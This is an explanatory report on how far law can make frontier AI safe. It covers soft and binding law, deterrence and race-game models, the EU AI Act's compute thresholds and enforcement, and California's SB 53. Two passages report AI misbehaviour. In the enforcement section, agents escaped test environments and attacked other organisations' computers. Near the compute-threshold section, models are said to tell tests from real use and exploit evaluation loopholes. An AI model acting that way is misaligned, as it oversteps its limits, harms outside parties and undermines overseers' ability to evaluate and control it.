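# The limits of law in AI safety, and what a broader consensus would need to include

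## What law can do for AI safety, and why some argue it is not enough

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Much of the concern centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make these models. Governments have begun to legislate for them. The European Union has its AI Act, and California and New York have statutes on frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, counted more than 1,200 AI bills introduced by US state lawmakers in 2025 and almost 150 enacted.

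People disagree about how much such laws can achieve by themselves. Some lawyers, developers and diplomats argue that statutes and treaties will not make frontier AI safe unless developers, governments and the public also share certain standards. Their opponents answer that shared standards without law are only good intentions, and that binding rules should come first. A third camp, influential in Washington, would prefer few new rules of any kind.

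### The terms

Binding law means statutes, regulations and treaties whose breach has legal consequences. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is an example. Soft law means written commitments, codes and declarations that state expectations but cannot be enforced in court. The accord that President Trump and several technology executives unveiled at the White House in September 2026 is soft law. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, the companies promised to monitor their own models, have a team check that monitoring, bring in outside auditors and accept independent board-level oversight. Trump described these promises as "morally binding", which implies that they are not legally binding.

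A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow, written or not. OpenAI published a long safety report, called a "system card", with its GPT-4 model in 2023, though no statute required one. Publishing a card became a norm as other leading developers did the same and outsiders began to complain when a card was late or thin. A technical standard is narrower. It specifies how to build, measure or manage something, and engineers and companies usually write it together in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. That body's standard ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Companies adopt it voluntarily unless a law or a contract obliges them to.

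Finally, consensus means agreement among developers, states and publics on specified points, though they need not share their reasons. In September 2026, the United States and China reached a limited consensus when they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lee Kwang-hyung, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, suggests that China's interest in controlling advanced AI comes in large part from wanting to preserve its political system and social stability. The channel could work even though American officials do not share that motive.

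### What law does well

A statute can compel a developer to run tests, keep records and report accidents, whether or not its managers agree. Courts can make a developer pay the people it has injured, and the state can punish developers that break the law. These powers also apply to companies that would never have signed a voluntary pledge.

Law can bind developers who disagree with it, which an open letter cannot do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Over thirty thousand people signed it, but developers who disliked it were free to ignore it. According to a post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, the letter shaped the agenda of the British government's AI Safety Summit that year, but no regulation followed.

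Compensation does not need a new statute. The Institute for Law & AI has published a proposal for how judges could handle personal injuries caused by autonomous AI agents. The proposal centres on foreseeability, meaning whether a defendant could have anticipated the harm. Judges would keep existing doctrine where it already favours the injured person. They would use clear categories, rather than case-by-case inquiries, to decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care, but would still examine the facts of each case to decide whether the defendant broke that duty and caused the injury. The aim is to help victims without making developers liable for everything.

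Punishment needs some adjustment because criminal law is built around human minds. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point out that concepts such as intent do not necessarily fit AI systems, which are not legal persons and have no legal duties of their own. The California and New York statutes get around this by referring to conduct by a model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, and they impose the sanctions on the company.

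Another advantage of law is that, in a democracy, its rules ideally come from transparent and publicly accountable procedures, as Kolt and colleagues stress. Developers, by contrast, mostly write the policies for their models themselves, with little public input.

Tshilidzi Marwala objects in United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* (2026) that law typically enters after the harm to assign responsibility, and seldom prevents anything in advance. That is mostly true of lawsuits. Kang (2026), in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, reports lawyers' doubts that anyone could sue to stop an AI disaster before it strikes. But it is not true of law as a whole. Regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers and approve drugs before doctors prescribe them. Whether lawmakers could build something comparable for frontier AI depends on what they know and whom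 their laws can reach, which the arguments below address.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Law is not enough" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The claim that law is not enough can mean that law needs technical standards which legislators cannot write. A parliament can require "adequate" testing for whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it cannot define an adequate test, because the science of measuring this is still young. The EU's lawmakers accepted this limit when they drafted the AI Act. They stated the requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and left much of the detail to the European standards bodies. On this reading, legislators still set the requirements and delegate the technical work, and the remedy is money, expertise and a decent standards process.

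The claim that law is not enough can also mean that law needs professional norms if people are to follow it in spirit. A developer required to publish a safety plan can publish a vague one, and a developer required to run a test can do so without trying very hard to make the model fail. United Nations University makes a similar point about courts, where an algorithm that explains its decisions, as a rule might require, can still mislead the defendant. If anything prevents this, it is engineers and managers who would consider it bad work. Such norms take time to form. Lee Jae-min, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, notes that international law journals now ask authors whether they used AI, and that some forbid it, others allow it for editing, and others allow almost any use that the author explains. Legal academics have not yet settled on a norm, even though their profession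 is fairly homogeneous and the stakes are modest.

Some also argue that national law needs agreement between states. A model trained in Silicon Valley can be in use in Nairobi within seconds, as Völkerrechtsblog puts it, so no single government controls what reaches its people. The Indian Express describes four competing approaches: binding legislation in the EU, voluntary pledges in the United States, state direction in China, and a loose international layer of principles and declarations. It judges that none is enough alone. The essay *Global Minds, Local Governance* similarly finds the current patchwork insufficient and proposes that states cooperate on core matters while leaving room for national variation.

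These claims can be true or false independently, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others, though advocates often use it that way. For example, every state could sign the same treaty while nobody knew how to test a model properly, and a country with excellent tests and conscientious engineers could still face dangers from AI developed abroad.

### Rules that come late

The pacing problem is that technology can change faster than the rules made for it. Legislators need time to study a technology, bargain and vote, and agencies then need more time to write guidance. Developers keep releasing models in the meantime, so by the time a rule takes effect, the systems it was written for may no longer be the ones that matter. International agreements take even longer. The Indian Express notes that a United Nations expert group on cyberspace first met in 2004 and produced its voluntary norms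 only in 2015, and doubts that such a process can keep up with AI. American states enacted 150 AI laws in a year, which shows that legislatures can act, but not that their rules will suit next year's models.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a harder version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do, so they do not know what to change. By the time the harm is plain, firms have invested in the technology, users depend on it, and other products rely on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. A faster legislature would not escape this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, because it would be acting before the harm was known and would make mistakes as a result.

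Frontier AI fits the description rather well. Lee Kwang-hyung observes that it is used across the economy, science and defence, so it becomes entrenched in many places at once. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse when they turn out badly. A law might do this by setting fixed review dates or letting a regulator change technical details without a new statute.

Lawyers have a good reply to part of this, because much law is deliberately general. An analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, notes that the International Court of Justice has affirmed that the prohibition on the use of force and the law of armed conflict apply to all weapons, whatever technology they use. Courts and governments extend old rules to new facts, which the analysis calls "evolutionary interpretation". A duty to take reasonable care needs no amendment when a new model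 appears. The reply is weaker for specific rules, and weakest for rules that contain numbers.

Norms do not solve Collingridge's dilemma either. Developers who agree on a safety practice this year are guessing about the models of two years from now, just as legislators are. Developers can revise the practice faster because they don't need a legislative vote, but that is also why critics do not trust such practices to last.

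### Rules that run out

General rules last longer than specific ones, but somebody has to decide later what they mean. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic account of this problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers a family car, but its words alone do not settle whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy. General terms have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, a feature that Hart called open texture. Better drafting shrinks the fringe but cannot remove it, because drafters do not foresee every case and have not decided what they would want in the ones they miss.

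Suppose a statute requires developers to test every new model before release. A developer gives an existing model a longer memory and lets it operate other companies' computers, but only the developer's own staff use it. Competent lawyers, including some employed by the developer, could argue either way about whether this is a new model and whether it has been released.

Economists such as Oliver Hart reached a similar conclusion by studying contracts. Two parties cannot write down what each must do in every circumstance, because some circumstances they cannot foresee, some would cost too much to describe, and in others no court could check what happened. Every real contract is therefore incomplete, and much depends on who has the right to decide in cases it does not cover. In frontier AI that is usually the developer, whose staff understand the system and see problems first. The argument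 for professional norms is most persuasive here, because if the people making these decisions share a sense of what careful work looks like, they will handle the cases the text does not cover better than it requires.

Kolt and colleagues discuss "legal alignment", the design of AI systems that follow legal rules and use legal methods. They treat it as a lower bound on good behaviour, not a full solution, and accept that law will sometimes give such systems incomplete guidance. For those cases, they suggest borrowing techniques that judges use, such as analogy with earlier cases, settled rules for reading a text, or appeal to the purpose of a provision, but they add that AI systems cannot yet make the complex value judgements this takes.

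Rules can be useful even when they are incomplete, and contract law and accident law have managed with such rules for centuries. Incomplete rules leave someone with discretion over doubtful cases, but it doesn't follow that this should be a developer. A legislature can give those cases to a regulator or a court, and people who want law to come first would have it do so.

### What a breach costs

Suppose that the rule is clear and covers the case. A company still has to find it worth obeying. Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). A firm gains an amount G by breaking a rule. With probability p the authorities detect the breach, and then the firm pays a penalty F. If it cares about nothing but money, it complies only when

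p × F > G

Suppose, hypothetically, that skipping a month of safety tests is worth $100 million to a developer and that an inspector would notice one time in ten. The penalty would then have to exceed $1 billion to make compliance more profitable. If the statute caps the penalty at $50 million, no amount of inspection would make compliance more profitable, because even a developer certain to be caught would come out $50 million ahead.

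All three quantities pose problems in frontier AI. Detection is hard because most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. The gain from a breach rises as competition intensifies. And a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm from a disaster exceeds the company's assets.

Norms affect this calculation in two ways. Employees who believe in a rule are more likely to report a breach, which raises p, and a damaged reputation with customers and recruits adds to F. Both effects strengthen a legal penalty, and norms would do less without one. The inequality leaves out people who obey because they think a rule is right or its maker legitimate. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*, which drew on interviews with Chicago residents, found that legitimacy predicted everyday compliance better than fear of punishment did. How far that holds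 for companies in a race is uncertain.

### One law, two developers

So far we have assumed one lawmaker whose rules reach everybody. But frontier developers work in different countries, and a small game shows why this matters. Developers A and B each choose to be fast or cautious, where being cautious means testing fully before release. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cautious | B fast |
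|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 3 by being cautious and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being cautious and 1 by going fast. A does better by going fast in both cases, and so does B by the same reasoning. Both therefore go fast and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were cautious. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill doesn't change it as long as the payoffs stay the same.

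Now a government fines fast development, and the fine costs a developer 2.

| | B cautious | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A fast** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each developer now does better by choosing caution, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other is cautious and 0 instead of −1 if the other chooses speed. Both are therefore cautious, both get 3, and nobody pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect, because without a fine speed gains a developer 1 in either case. Becker's inequality applies here too. If inspectors catch an offender with probability p, a fine of 2 has an expected value of 2p, so it deters speed only when p is greater than one half.

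Now suppose the fine applies only to A, because B is in another country. B's payoffs are the same as they were without the fine, so B goes fast. Against a fast rival, A would get 0 for caution and −1 for speed, so A stays cautious and gets 0, while B gets 4. A's own government has left A worse off than A would have been with no law, and one developer is still going fast.

Politicians who oppose national rules mostly argue that restraint would give China an advantage. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) describes this fear in both Washington and Beijing, each worried that restraint would give the other a strategic advantage.

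The argument depends, however, on the payoff of 4 for racing ahead of a cautious rival, which assumes that a developer would rather do this than join the rival in caution. If that assumption is wrong, perhaps because a frontier model built in haste endangers the company and the country that built it, then the payoffs might be 4 each for mutual caution and only 3 for racing ahead of a cautious rival.

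| | B cautious | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A cautious** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A fast** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by matching B's choice, whether that is caution or speed. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both cautious or both fast, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will be cautious. A's expected payoff is 4q from caution and 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, from speed, so caution is better when q exceeds one half. The developers therefore don't need the threat of a fine to choose caution, but each needs grounds for thinking it more likely than not that the other will hold back. A credible promise, with some way of checking it, could provide those grounds.

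So it matters a great deal which table describes the real world, and the participants' statements are ambiguous. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, said even developers who are truly worried fear slowing down because competitors could pull ahead. Developers could have that fear in either game. Lee Kwang-hyung calls the rivalry between the United States and China a prisoner's dilemma, but he attributes it to mutual distrust, which prevents cooperation in the assurance game. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each country would race even if it trusted the other completely. If Lee is right about the cause, the prospects for cooperation are better than the term "prisoner's dilemma" implies.

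Others think they are worse. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions for a coordination failure that resists the usual remedies: several independent actors, a choice that harms others, a higher payoff for defecting whatever the rest do, a collective loss when everyone defects, and barriers to enforcement. He finds all five in AI development, in a more severe form than in nuclear arms control. The paper is a preliminary draft by a consultant, and its ranking is better read as an argument than a measurement. The third condition does not hold in an assurance game, so anyone who doubts that racing alone is worth it will not accept the conclusion.

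Dasdan does consider one important way to sustain caution, which is repeated play. Players who meet repeatedly can remain cautious even with the first table's payoffs, if each threatens to go fast forever once the other does. Let δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Lasting caution is worth 3/(1 − δ). A single betrayal brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Caution holds when δ is at least one third, so the players don't need much patience. But the result also requires that the game has no known last round and that each player can see what the other did. Dasdan argues that AI development does not meet these conditions. A developer who expected to win the whole contest in one move would have little reason to care about later rounds, and much of what developers do is invisible from outside.

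Borders limit the law less than they do in the example of the one-sided fine, because a government can attach its rules to its market instead of its territory, so that B has to comply in order to sell there. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with the EU's members, to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and on independent audits. In the game, this puts some of the fine back on B. The amount depends on how much B wants those customers, and the rules would not cover a model that B builds for its own army.

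A treaty would formally bind both sides, but governments would first have to agree on what they fear. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* (Goldberg) finds that their perceptions of the risk diverge sharply, particularly between richer and poorer countries. Governments would then have to comply, and a powerful state can treat binding law as though it were nonbinding. Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, recounts that when a tribunal in The Hague ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea, Beijing called the ruling a scrap of paper and carried on.

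### The case for putting law first

Many lawyers think law is stronger than norms, contrary to the impression this report may have given so far. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) treats company leaders' own warnings about AI as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that frontier development and deployment can be subject to constraints that others verify, report on and independently audit.

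Part of their case is that, historically, law has often set the norm. In 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court still held the owner liable. It reasoned that a whole trade can be slow to adopt available precautions, so industry custom was no defence. A court that took this line with AI developers could rule that their common practice was inadequate without waiting for them to agree on good practice.

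In *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, Johnston (2023) argues that democratic law is essentially equivalent to a society's shared ethics, because legislating is how a society negotiates its values and writes them down. He therefore rejects the opposition between law and consensus. He adds that anyone can read a statute, unlike the values inside a neural network, and that legislatures and courts can revise it as circumstances change. In his view, the slowness that others complain of protects people against hasty change, and this protection will matter more when AI speeds everything up. Johnston wants both humans and AI systems to know the law, try to follow it, and face effective intervention when they break it.

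This proposal has two gaps. First, the equivalence of law and shared values is most plausible inside a democracy, and there is no world legislature to play the same role between states. Second, the proposal depends on AI systems that reliably follow the law, and how to build them is an open technical problem that law cannot solve. Kolt and colleagues sympathise with the general idea but are more cautious. They see legal alignment as a supplement to other safety methods, not a replacement for regulating developers.

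A second part of the case for law is that voluntary norms do not last without it. Abiri (2025) records in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Google promised in 2018 not to use AI for weapons and has since quietly dropped the promise. No court could stop it from doing so. Marwala, writing for United Nations University, says that self-regulation without democratic backing and enforceable accountability merely expresses the preferences of whoever adopts it. Companies may even need legal permission to adopt shared norms, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) already advise AI labs on limiting this legal risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

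The claim that "law is not enough" may also serve as an excuse for delay. Abiri quotes the submissions that AI companies sent to the US government in 2025. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with federal agencies and warned that state laws could impose burdensome compliance requirements. Google asked Congress and the administration to override state laws on frontier models. A company can sincerely believe that law needs the support of norms and also find the belief convenient. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on AI systems able to outcompete humanity. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he criticizes even the company heads who now call for slower development. He argues that slowing down does nothing about the threat such systems would pose, and that only a prohibition by governments could prevent it.

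The suspicion is fair, but it applies to people who misuse the argument by citing the insufficiency of law as a reason to oppose a statute. If law is insufficient, it follows that AI safety requires law and something more.

Abiri's own thesis is the most developed of these. He gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a nation must give up safety rules to win the AI race, and he asks whether deregulation delivers the national security it promises. He argues that it does not produce a lasting lead, since the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also denies that rules generally slow innovation, because clear ones reduce uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. Finally, he argues that racing fails to make a country safer because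 it spreads dangerous capabilities to everyone. When each state deregulates for fear of the others, all of them end up exposed, as in the cell of the game where both developers go fast.

The evidence for these points is uneven. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment, as Abiri acknowledges, and carbon standards are not much like safety tests for a language model. The shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion. Abiri takes it to mean that a lead is hardly worth having, but Lee Kwang-hyung cites a newer figure, an American lead of only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, and infers that the balance could quickly reverse if Washington slowed down. The size of the gap cannot settle their disagreement, which is over whether being ahead for a few months brings anything permanent.

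### The case against new rules of either kind

Opponents of new rules see regulation itself as a danger. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on the AI race that year, said America would beat China by innovating faster, not by burdening its developers with European-style rules. Abiri quotes both as examples of the thinking he opposes. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also rejected any centralised international control of AI, The Indian Express reports.

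Rules that delay AI also delay the large benefits it may bring in medicine, science and wages. Lawmakers know little about the harms, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma and a good reason to wait. The one-sided fine shows what happens if one country binds itself and its rival does not. Lee Kwang-hyung, who takes the risks of AI seriously, suspects that calls for restraint may mix real concern with an attempt by market leaders to protect their position, since barriers raised before latecomers arrive favour the companies already in the market.

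This argument relies partly on a picture of China as an unregulated rival, which is only half accurate. Beijing loosened its rules on generative AI in 2023, dropping a licensing requirement from the draft. But the final version, as Abiri explains, kept strict content rules, security assessments and a duty to register algorithms with the state. These rules have more to do with political control than with the dangers that worry safety researchers.

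The worry that rules will protect incumbents is harder to dismiss, and it is a stronger objection to private norms than to statutes. A legislature that protects the leading companies has to do so in public, and voters and courts can undo it. When the leading companies agree among themselves on what responsible development requires, a newcomer that suspects the terms were written to exclude it can appeal only to competition law.

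## Binding laws in force: the European AI Act and the US state statutes

The European Union and California have gone furthest in writing binding law for frontier AI. In the EU, a regulator can demand a developer's documents, test its models and fine it. California mostly requires developers to publish how they manage risk, and it penalises those that break their own published rules. New York has a similar statute. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to override the states.

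### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, mainly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Regulating by use does not suit a model that can draft letters, write software and answer questions about viruses, because nobody can predict what people will use it for. Lawmakers therefore added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models.

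That chapter sorts models largely by the computation that went into training them, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Engineers commonly estimate the total as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP.

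According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent,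 either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

According to the online guide *EU AI Act*, the provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. These systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

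### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes the vague duty to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" more definite. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework for managing these risks, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and test each model against that level. By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In many cases it must also let outside evaluators test the model.

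Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. When the Code came out, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

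The Code is soft law, but the duties behind it are binding, so Meta's refusal does not exempt it from them. Article 55(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard is ready. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

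Much of the Code's safety chapter formalises the contents of safety frameworks that leading developers had been publishing since 2023. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. The chapter's reliance on these frameworks supports the view that law needs professional norms to draw on, at least for rules as technical as these. The chapter would have been much harder to write in 2021, when there was hardly any practice to formalise.

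### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not penalise anyone who ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Developers of some of the world's most advanced models received requests about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part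 in informal talks with the AI Office. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the company's model.

In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments during the summer and attacked other organisations' computers, and in November it sent more questions (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps not before January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information, and four months into enforcement the Commission has announced no fine.

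A case against the two companies would also test how far the Act reaches. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, not models under test. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, a developer's duties would begin only after its precautions had failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

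The AI Office is small for this work. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures for computation and test results.

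Enforcement also strains relations with the United States. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Any large fine under the AI Act would probably fall on an American company too.

Meanwhile, the EU has postponed another part of the Act. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU delayed these duties partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. The same package bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual content from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers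 could act quickly on this ban because the conduct is easy to describe and hardly anyone defends it.

### What a 3 per cent fine deters

A provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Becker's inequality, under which a breach is profitable if the gain exceeds the expected penalty, gives a rough idea of how much the fine deters providers.

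A developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion risks a fine of at most $1.5 billion. If it puts the chance of detection at 50 per cent, the expected fine is $0.75 billion. The developer takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If a month of further testing would cost it a fifth of that, skipping the tests would save it about $0.83 billion, slightly more than the expected fine.

The fine could be lower, since 3 per cent is a ceiling, but the Commission can also take a model off the European market. If Europe provides a fifth of this developer's turnover, a year's exclusion would cost it $10 billion in sales, and even a one-in-ten chance of that adds $1 billion to the expected cost of a breach. The threat will deter the developer only if it believes the Commission might act, which is why the first cases matter so much. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that pressed the Commission to act early,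 told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

The percentage also works badly for a company with a dangerous model and few customers. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, regardless of its valuation.

### Why a compute threshold ages

Lawmakers chose training computation as a threshold because it is convenient. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and outsiders can estimate the amount from the number of chips and how long they run. But computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two changes over time.

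Algorithms improve, so developers need less computation to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continues, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

after t months. A capability that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in two years' time, and after that a developer could reach it without crossing the EU's threshold. California's threshold is ten times higher, and at this rate algorithms gain a factor of ten in about 27 months. The estimate is rough (the authors' own range ran from about five months to fourteen), but even the slow end of it would make a fixed number obsolete within a few years.

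Developers can also use more computation when a model answers questions instead of when they train it, which is known as inference-time scaling. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, the total rises about a hundredfold. Bengio and colleagues report that inference-time scaling has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. None of this computation counts towards the EU's threshold or California's. California does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, so its definition covers part of the shift away from initial training.

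As a result, a newer model can be more capable than its predecessor despite taking less computation to train. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that this happened when OpenAI followed GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a clearer example because it published its figures. It trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for R1, which in January 2025 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding.

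A recital to the EU AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve and supplementing it with measures of capability. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, which it can do without a new statute. The Commission says the threshold is under review, but the consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original number. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

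Changing the computation threshold is easier than replacing it with one based on capability. A capability threshold would track the danger better, but regulators would need tests that developers and outsiders both accept. Bengio and colleagues find that such testing has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. People cannot yet measure capability reliably, so for now computation is the measure they can agree on, even though it is a poor one.

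### California, New York and the states behind them

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

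*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies, such as a biological attack.

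Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside evaluators and secure their models against theft. They must also report to the state on risks from models they use internally, which the EU's law addresses less clearly. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. The statute also sets deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents and protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers.

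The legislature specified the topics a framework must cover, but not what the developer must commit to on each. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but need not use any. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so each added commitment is another they could violate, which gives their lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose. Publicity encourages fuller and more specific commitments, because journalists, employees and rivals can compare the frameworks.

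SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.002 per cent of a year's sales for the developer with a turnover of $50 billion. Frontier developers below the revenue line have duties under the statute but face no penalty. If SB 53 changes what companies do, it must be mainly because they don't want the attorney general to accuse them in court of breaking their own safety rules.

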